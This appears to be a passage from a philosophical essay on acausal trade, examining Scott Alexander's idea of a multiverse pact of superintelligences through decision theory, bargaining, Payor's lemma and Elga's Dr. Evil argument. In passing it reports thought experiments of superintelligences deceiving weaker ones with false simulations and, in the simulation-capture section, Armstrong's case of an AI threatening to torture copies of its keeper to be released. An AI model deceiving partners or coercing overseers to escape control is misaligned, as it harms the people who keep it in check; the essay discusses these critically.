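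Deception is more likely when one side can compute much more than the other. The commenter deciusbrutus imagined "superduperintelligences" that join the pact, collect its benefits and secretly break their word. Kokotajlo replied that the other members' simulations would reveal the plan. Accurate simulations would, but beleester suggested that a greater intelligence might fool a lesser one into trusting a false simulation. The lesser intelligence's best defence is to refuse any deal it can't check, which would leave the most powerful rulers to trade mainly with one another.

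A commenter called rahien.din raised a related problem from economics. Bengt Holmström proved that when a team's members can hide how hard they work, no rule for dividing their output can distribute all of it, be stable and be efficient. Kokotajlo answered that members of the pact rewrite their goals so that they no longer want to shirk, and that the others can observe everything a member does until the rewriting is complete. This is a good answer for agents who can inspect one another, but not for those relying on general knowledge.

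### Who would join

Alexander writes that every sane superintelligence would join the pact because joining is always better, even for a selfish agent. Rice disagrees. He borrows a point from Yudkowsky to argue that an AI that starts with causal decision theory would adopt a different theory, "son-of-CDT", rather than change itself into an updateless agent.

Suppose the AI rewrites its own code at noon and later faces Newcomb's problem. If the predictor reads the code at one o'clock, the rewrite affects the prediction, so the AI should make itself take only the closed box. If the predictor read the code at eleven, the rewrite is too late to affect the prediction, so the AI should make itself take both boxes. A predictor in another universe is like the one who read the code at eleven, because nothing the AI does to its code can affect the prediction. The AI therefore never sees a reason to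 become an acausal trader. Rice expects universes ruled by such AIs to be isolated pockets that the other superintelligences ignore.

The AI might still cooperate if it suspected that a member of the pact was simulating it. Its choice could then affect what the member did, which is a reason to cooperate under causal decision theory. But the AI would have to take the suspicion seriously and care about what happened in the member's universe.

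Agents that care only about their own universes gain nothing from the pact, and those that care more about their own universes than about others may prefer a different one. The commenter bobzymandias imagined aliens who value eating babies, and whose superintelligence values it most in its own universe. The superintelligence won't accept less baby-eating there in exchange for slightly more across the multiverse, so it rejects the universal pact and makes a rival one with superintelligences that can tolerate baby-eating and want things it is willing to give.

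The pact might also have no reason to reward agents that cooperate unconditionally. Barasz and colleagues describe PrudentBot, which cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against a program that always cooperates. Before cooperating, it checks that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot loses nothing by exploiting an unconditional cooperator, so a pact of PrudentBots would take that agent's help and give nothing back.

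Stuart Armstrong, commenting under Alexander's post as meltedcheesefondue, suggested that there may be several networks of acausal trade, with humans in only one. His 2017 series of posts, available on GreaterWrong, analysed how such networks shrink. In his example, two agents can each raise the other's utility by giving up some of their own. An agent that has already given x loses x per unit on the next small amount, so giving x uses up x²/2 in total. If both agents certainly exist, each gives 1, loses 1/2 and receives 1, for a net gain of 1/2.

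Now suppose each believes that the other exists only with probability q. Each gives until the cost of giving more reaches q, so it gives q and pays q²/2. It receives q with probability q, which is worth q². Its expected gain is

q² − q²/2 = q²/2

When q is 1/2, the gain falls to 1/8, a quarter of what it was. Armstrong calls this a double decrease, because the partner is less likely to exist and gives less if it does. The effect is worse if agents join only when they see a benefit, since some drop out as the network shrinks. The effect disappears if the agents follow terms they would have accepted before knowing which of them would exist.

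If every coherent universe exists, the other agent certainly exists somewhere, but you may still be wrong about how much weight its universe has, what it wants or whether it is trading with you. Those doubts would reduce trade just as doubt about its existence would.

In Armstrong's model, networks also have a strong reason to merge. In a network of n + 1 agents that all exist, each agent gains n/2, provided that helping several of them at once saves nothing compared with helping them separately. If two networks of ten became one network of twenty, each member's gain would rise from 4.5 to 9.5. A commenter on Critch's later post *acausal normalcy* pictures the natural set of partners as everyone who honestly tries to work out the common norms and follow them, which automatically excludes exploiters. So agents that understand one another and have compatible values should tend towards a single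 network. Separate networks would persist where members can't model each other, want incompatible things or disagree about what is fair.

### On what terms

Even willing partners have to settle on the same deal. In the earlier example, a unit of X makes 2 clips or 1 tack, and a unit of Y makes 1 clip or 2 tacks. Suppose the paperclip maker rules a universe with 100 units of Y, and the thumbtack maker rules a larger one with 200 units of X. In every deal below, the paperclip maker turns all its Y into tacks. The deals differ in how much X the thumbtack maker turns into clips.

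| Rule | X used for clips | Clips | Tacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| Equal gains | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Nash bargain | 125 | 250 | 275 |
| Largest total | 200 | 400 | 200 |

The paperclip maker would prefer the Nash bargain, and the thumbtack maker would prefer equal gains. They can't haggle, and Löb's theorem doesn't help them choose between the two rules. If each cooperates only when it can prove that the other will follow its preferred rule, they make no deal, although both would have been better off under either rule.

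Nobody has shown that bargaining has one right answer. If it does, perfectly rational agents might all find the same rule, just as Hofstadter's schoolchildren both get 39 when they do the same sum. Armstrong expects agents with the broadest ideas of fairness to belong to the largest networks but to gain less from each partner. In another approach, which Levine describes, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer look for changes to a game that leave none of the parties worse off, however their agents would have played it. This could make a failure to agree less harmful, but the parties would still have to divide whatever gains remained.

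Another difficulty arises if the members disagree about probabilities. Harsanyi's theorem, which gives each member a fixed weight, assumes that they agree. Suppose the two makers merge with equal weights and have 100 units of resources, each enough to make one clip or one tack. They will soon learn whether their universe will expand forever. The paperclip maker thinks there is a 90% chance that it will, and the thumbtack maker thinks there is a 10% chance. If they split the resources evenly, each gets 50 of its own product. But if they agree to make only clips if the universe will expand forever and only tacks if it won't, each expects 90 of its own product, so both prefer the bet.

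Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell proved the general result in 2017. To be efficient, a merged agent must multiply each member's starting weight by the probability that member gave to what the agent has since observed. In the example, if the universe turns out to expand forever, equal weights become 9 to 1 in favour of clips. Influence therefore shifts towards whoever predicted better. A merged agent that kept its weights fixed would pass up deals that all its members wanted at the start.

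Superintelligences might agree about everything they could prove and still disagree about how much each universe counts, because the measure of simplicity depends on the choice of programming language. No observation could show which was right, but they could trade on the difference. Each would accept less influence in universes it thought unimportant in exchange for more in those it thought important. Rice expects a universal law to contain many conditional rules, such as what to do in a universe with a particular resource. So even if all the superintelligences joined a single pact, its blend of values could differ between universes.

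## Would the pact be the moral law, and would it reach us?

### From the coin toss to equal weights

Even if the pact formed, it could give its strongest members the most say. In *The Hour I First Believed*, Alexander tries to avoid this problem with a story about charity. A beggar asks a rich man for money. He says that God decided which of them would be rich, and that before the decision he resolved to give to the other man if he became the rich one, provided the other man would have done the same for him. Anyone who pays in the counterfactual mugging has a similar reason to pay here.

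Alexander thinks this takes us most of the way to the veil of ignorance, which the philosopher John Rawls used to ask what rules people would accept if they didn't know their place in society. Alexander admits that he is ignoring complications, such as whether the beggar can predict the rich man's choices and whether the beggar really made his resolution before he knew he was poor.

The veil could settle the earlier dispute over terms, in which the paperclip maker ruled the smaller universe and the thumbtack maker the larger. Suppose a fair coin had decided which of them got which, with each universe's resources suited to making the other's product. Before the toss, each could expect these amounts of its own product:

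| Rule | In the smaller universe | In the larger universe | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 100 | 200 | 150 |
| Equal gains | 200 | 300 | 250 |
| Nash bargain | 250 | 275 | 262.5 |
| Largest total | 400 | 200 | 300 |

Both would choose the largest total, which is the aim of a pact with equal weights. The ruler of the larger universe then gains nothing, but an updateless agent keeps the deal anyway. Rawls thought that people behind the veil would protect whoever ended up worst off. On that view they would choose the Nash bargain, which gives everyone at least 250. So the veil supports utilitarianism only if the agents behind it care about nothing except their expected gains.

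The example also depends on each transfer helping the recipient more than it hurts the giver. If all resources were alike and each agent valued every item equally, an even chance of 90 or 10 would be as good as a certain 50, and the strong would have no reason to share.

### Which lottery, and who is in it

No actual lottery decided which superintelligences would be strong, and Rice objects that it isn't clear which lottery the members should imagine. Some of them may never have had a chance of being strong, perhaps because their values are too complicated or because they want to leave resources unused. The veil of ignorance gives the strong no reason to favour an agent whose place they could never have taken. Rice also notes that people have used veil-of-ignorance reasoning to reach different conclusions. Wei Dai used it to argue that we might care less about the value lost if civilisation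 never spreads through space, while Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used it to give more weight to worldviews that focus on the long term.

Stuart Armstrong's series on acausal trade describes a "pre-existence deal", in which every agent accepts terms as if it didn't yet know whether it would exist. The deal includes agents that don't exist and even some that can't. All of them then maximise one joint utility function, as Alexander's pact requires. Armstrong thinks agents could make this deal but doubts that they would. An agent gains nothing at the moment it accepts. The agents would need to share the same starting probabilities, although nothing seems to make them do so. They would also have to decide how much effort to spend on excluding logically impossible partners, such as an agent that would exist only if 507 divided by 13 were 40.

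It is also unclear whom the pact should count. Rice points out that counting every being would reward those that breed fastest. Counting one superintelligence per universe would give a different total from the one utilitarians have in mind. Alexander moves from the utility of everyone "willing to join" to the utility of everyone, but a mouse can't join a pact. A utilitarian counts the mouse's pain for its own sake, while the pact counts it only if some member cares about mice.

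If the equal-weights step fails, members' influence will depend on their power. In a comment on Alexander's post, Kokotajlo accepted this as the best way to resolve conflicts but denied that it amounts to benevolence. He thought the result would be better than anarchy and war but "still worse than heaven". Few ethical theories say that people's interests matter in proportion to their power. Contractarians might accept such a pact more readily, since some of them ground morality in bargains for mutual advantage. But critics have long complained that these bargains neglect anyone with nothing to offer.

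### What the blend would contain

Even equal weights wouldn't make the pact good if most of its members wanted strange things. Kokotajlo suggested that most of them might be AIs with goals their makers never intended. Rice agrees that this could happen if most civilisations fail to give their AIs the right values. Many of those AIs would then have values that looked good when someone programmed them but weren't what anyone really wanted. This is why Rice expects the universal law to seem alien to us.

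How much this matters depends on how the pact combines goals. Suppose that 1% of a million members want conscious beings to flourish, and each of the others wants a different useless object. If all resources are alike and the pact adds up everyone's utility on the same scale, flourishing has a weight of 10,000 and each object has a weight of 1. The pact would therefore devote everything to flourishing, but the other 99% would get nothing and would refuse to join. If the pact instead gave each member an equal share of the resources, only 1% would go to flourishing.

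Another objection, from Peter Gerdes, was that satisfying the members' goals wouldn't always improve anyone's life. If a member were determined to torture itself, the pact would help it do so, whereas Gerdes wants beings not to suffer, whatever their goals are. Another commenter, Said Achmiz, replied that "utility" in these discussions usually means a measure of preferences, so Gerdes was using the word in a different sense. That clarifies what the pact would maximise, but it doesn't answer Gerdes's moral objection. Utilitarians who care about pleasure and pain would give no weight to the goals of a paperclip maker that feels nothing.

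Angra Mainyu, also commenting under the post, pointed out that an entity that values the moral law above everything still isn't identical to that law. Many members of the pact wouldn't value morality, and would accept the terms while still preferring a universe full of paperclips.

### Shared norms instead of a shared goal

Andrew Critch has a more modest picture of what distant agents would agree on. In *acausal normalcy* (2023), he argues that civilisations would do better to work out what most others would approve of than to negotiate with them one at a time. They could also settle on norms and refuse to trade with those who broke them. He thinks moral philosophy, and to some extent theology, has already been doing something like this.

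It may seem circular for everyone to follow a norm because everyone would follow it. Critch answers with Payor's lemma, a relative of Löb's theorem. Let x be "everyone follows the norm", and let □x again mean that x has a proof. Suppose the agents are built so that □(□x → x) → x. In other words, they follow the norm if they can prove that a proof of x would make x true. The rest follows in a few steps:

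1. If x is true, then □x → x is true as well, because a true statement follows from anything.
2. The same holds for provability, so □x → □(□x → x).
3. By assumption, □(□x → x) → x. Together with step 2, this gives □x → x.
4. We have now proved □x → x, so □(□x → x).
5. By the assumption again, x.

Unlike the proof of Löb's theorem, this needs no sentence that refers to its own provability.

Critch's best guess is that the shared norms would protect boundaries, such as skin, the walls of a home or the borders of a country. People tend to find "get my consent before entering my home" more important than a rule about copying each season's fashions. Under such norms, aliens would need our consent before visiting Earth, and distant civilisations would need it before filling our surroundings with copies of themselves. These norms are closer to ordinary decency than to Alexander's moral law, because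 an agent that maximised total utility would cross a boundary whenever doing so increased the total.

In a critical review below Critch's post, the reviewer agrees that agents would reason about one another without simulating everything, but doubts that their norms would look much like ours. For example, if most civilisations hated logarithmic spirals for some unknown reason, there would be a norm against them. The reviewer also finds little mathematical support for the emphasis on boundaries, and worries that powerful agents have less need to be nice. Humans might not be advanced enough to count, or our treatment of animals might already have marked us as defectors. The spiral example exposes a weakness in Critch's argument. He uses a lemma to show how agents could settle on a norm without an infinite regress, but the lemma works equally well for any norm.

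The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a similar possibility in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024). By the cosmic host he means whatever beings have preferences that dominate on the largest scale. He argues that we may have both moral and prudential reasons to build superintelligences that respect the host's norms.

### Why it might care about mortals

Alexander gave three reasons for thinking the superentity would care about us: some of its members had altruistic creators, we might build a future member, and we might earn its help by doing its will here.

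Nate Soares, an AI researcher who helped develop functional decision theory, has argued that decision theory won't get us good outcomes, though Noosphere89 and others on LessWrong disagree. Soares describes a variant of Newcomb's problem in which a being puts money in both boxes regardless of what you will choose. An agent that takes one box in the original problem takes both here, because it only wants the money. Likewise, a paperclip maker cooperates only if it expects this to produce more paperclips. Humans can get something from it by trade only if they have something to offer and its decision to cooperate affects whether it receives what they offer.

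This doesn't undermine Alexander's first reason, since members that value mortals would help them without getting anything in return. Even a small share of altruism might be enough, because looking after one planet's inhabitants would take very little of such an entity's resources. But whether it is enough would depend on how many mortals there are, and the altruistic members might have other priorities.

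The second reason conflicts with Alexander's earlier claim that every sane superintelligence joins because joining is in its interest. If that is so, the pact doesn't have to offer ours anything extra to join. Ours could hold out for better terms, but so could all the others. Our superintelligence would also have to want good things for us, so species that build indifferent AIs would have nobody to bargain for them.

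Soares's argument weakens the third reason most. The superentity may be able to predict whether we will obey, but we can't inspect it to see whether it will keep its side of the bargain. If we would behave the same either way, it gains nothing by doing so. We would be like the program that always cooperates, which PrudentBot exploits. Some of Soares's critics reply that trade can work through correlation between similar decisions, as in Oesterheld's argument. That would require our choices to be correlated with the superentity's, and the less its reasoning resembles ours, the harder this is to believe.

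We also don't know what the superentity wants. A commenter called tcheasdfjkl had expected Alexander to explain odd religious rules as the values of odd members. Alexander replied that he had thought of this but couldn't see how God could communicate "His actual utility function" to our universe, so we would be right about it only by coincidence. In the post he avoids the problem by saying that the superentity only asks us to be good, but that works only if the pact is the moral law.

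### Simulation capture

In simulation capture, the superentity would reward someone by running a thousand copies of that person, identical to the original up to the moment of death, and then letting the copies live on somewhere better. In Armstrong's version, an AI threatens to torture conscious copies of its keeper unless the keeper releases it. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, commented that he thought the idea came from the philosopher Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004).

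Elga imagines that Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base on the Moon. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies, sends him a message saying that it has made a duplicate of him in a replica of his base. The duplicate is reading the same message and having exactly the same experiences, and the Force will torture the duplicate if he doesn't surrender. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should think he is as likely to be the duplicate as the original, and should therefore surrender.

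Elga's argument uses a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads, and they duplicate him whatever the result. When he wakes, there are four possibilities: heads or tails, and Al or the duplicate. Elga makes three claims about how confident Al should be in heads:

1. Without further information, 10%.
2. If he learns that he is Al, still 10%, because the coin had no effect on the duplication.
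3. If he learns that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails, again 10%.

The second claim implies that "tails and Al" is nine times as likely as "heads and Al", and the third implies the same for "tails and duplicate". So the two tails possibilities are equally likely, at 45% each. "Heads and Al" is 5%, which leaves 5% for "heads and duplicate". Al should therefore give himself an even chance of being the duplicate.

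Elga defends the third claim with a variant in which the researchers let only Al wake up if the coin lands heads, and only the duplicate if it lands tails. If Al trusted his memories of being Al, he would wake up sure that the coin had landed heads, the unlikely outcome. But the duplicate would think the same if he woke up, and Elga says that neither would learn anything about the coin by waking up.

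Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) reply that this is circular, because the third claim is justified only if you already accept even odds. Suppose Al is 90% confident that he is Al, however the coin lands. Then "heads and Al" has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and "tails and duplicate" has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If he learns that one of these is true, his confidence in heads should be 50%. It stays at 10% only if he began with even odds. The philosopher Brian Weatherson, in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that Elga treats uncertainty as if it were risk. In a fair lottery you know the odds, but Al may have no odds for being one person or the other. Both objections weaken the case for exactly 50%, but neither gives Dr. Evil a good reason to be certain that he isn't the duplicate.

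Elga applies his principle only to people within the same possible world. This stops it from implying that you are as likely as not to be a brain in a vat, since such brains may exist only in other possible worlds. In Alexander's multiverse, the restriction no longer rules them out, because every coherent universe exists and some contain deluded brains with your experiences. He would need his weighting by simplicity to keep them from counting equally.

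Elga is uneasy about where the principle leads. Dr. Evil could protect himself in advance by making hundreds of brains with his experiences and arranging to torture any that surrendered. The Force could respond by making thousands, and he could then make millions, so the fate of the Earth would depend on a "brain race". Rival pacts could compete for the dead in the same way. Bobzymandias, who imagined the baby-eating pact, suggested that people who lived by its values would wake up after death in its simulations, and that this would be hell.

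### Do copies share one consciousness?

Elga's argument is about what you should believe. Nothing moves from Dr. Evil to his duplicate, and if he is the original he stays on the Moon. Alexander needs more than this because he promises that a dying person's experience will continue, so he relies on identical copies being one consciousness. He says that if a simulator runs a million copies of you and then makes them diverge from the original, 99.9999% of you is in the simulation.

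RavenclawPrefect asked whether a perfect replica of you on the Moon would make you half as conscious. If it did, someone near a distant star could send messages faster than light by making and destroying replicas. Alexander replied that nobody could make an accurate copy of you there, because the necessary information couldn't arrive faster than light. RavenclawPrefect answered that the experimenters could agree on a design for a mind before they separated. Placid Platypus then offered a better defence, comparing the replicas to a web page that two people have open. Each has the whole page, and if one closes it, the other doesn't notice any change.

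This defence removes the faster-than-light messages, but it also undermines the figure of 99.9999%. If the page isn't divided between the screens, adding screens doesn't move most of it onto the new ones. Another commenter, Jedediah, imagined cutting a simulator into slices like a loaf of bread, with each slice still running the whole simulation. Nobody inside would notice, yet it's unclear whether there would be one copy or twenty. Capture depends on how many copies there are, and there may be no right way to count them.

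Alexander's other reply was that each moment of a person is a pattern, and the next moment is whatever pattern follows from it. If a pattern continues in two places, it has two successors. He admitted that being connected to someone on the Moon is weird, but thought it no weirder than being connected to yourself a second from now. This is a more promising basis for an afterlife because it needs only one good continuation, however many copies there are. Huzuruth objected that you could punch a billion copies of him and his lip would never bleed. RavenclawPrefect thought there might be no fact to discover, since "me", like "France", is a useful label that stops working in strange enough cases.

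Rice raises the practical objection that, without a common clock, nobody can start a simulation at the moment someone dies in another universe. The superentity could start from the person's final state instead, but it would normally have to simulate the whole life to find out what that state was. If simulated people are conscious, this simulation would repeat all the suffering in that life before the superentity offered any reward.

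### Rewards and threats

Alexander's third conclusion allows for punishment as well as reward. Christiano pointed out that if you are the kind of person who responds to offers, others have a reason to make you offers, and you get free things. But if you are the kind who gives in to threats of torture, others have a reason to threaten you, and some may carry out the threat. It is therefore better to respond to rewards and ignore threats, and a superentity that can predict you will ignore its threats has less reason to make them.

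Alexander compares his idea to Roko's basilisk, but says that the superentity asks only for good behaviour and that we can expect its decisions to be just. If the blend of values were mostly arbitrary, neither reassurance would hold. Critch thinks fears like the basilisk come from focusing on the worst possible trades, and he doesn't believe that any ideas in acausal trade are dangerous to know. Humans also can't verify what happens in a simulation. As the commenter Urthman noted, this makes promises about simulated people as empty as threats, so the superentity has little to gain from either.

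### Whether it is all-powerful

Angra Mainyu argued that the superentity is weak even in universes where a member is in charge. Each member can affect only its own universe, and calling them all one agent doesn't give any of them more power. Every universe also has a history before its ruler appears, when creatures may suffer and nobody in the pact can step in. The members also wouldn't know everything if some universes are too complex for them to simulate.

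These limits let Alexander answer one traditional objection. The commenter moridinamael pointed out that, given the suffering in our world, the superentity is either not all-powerful or not all-good, and Alexander can accept that it is not all-powerful. But it could then help us only through copies of us in universes that its members already control, and if those copies aren't us, it can't help us at all.
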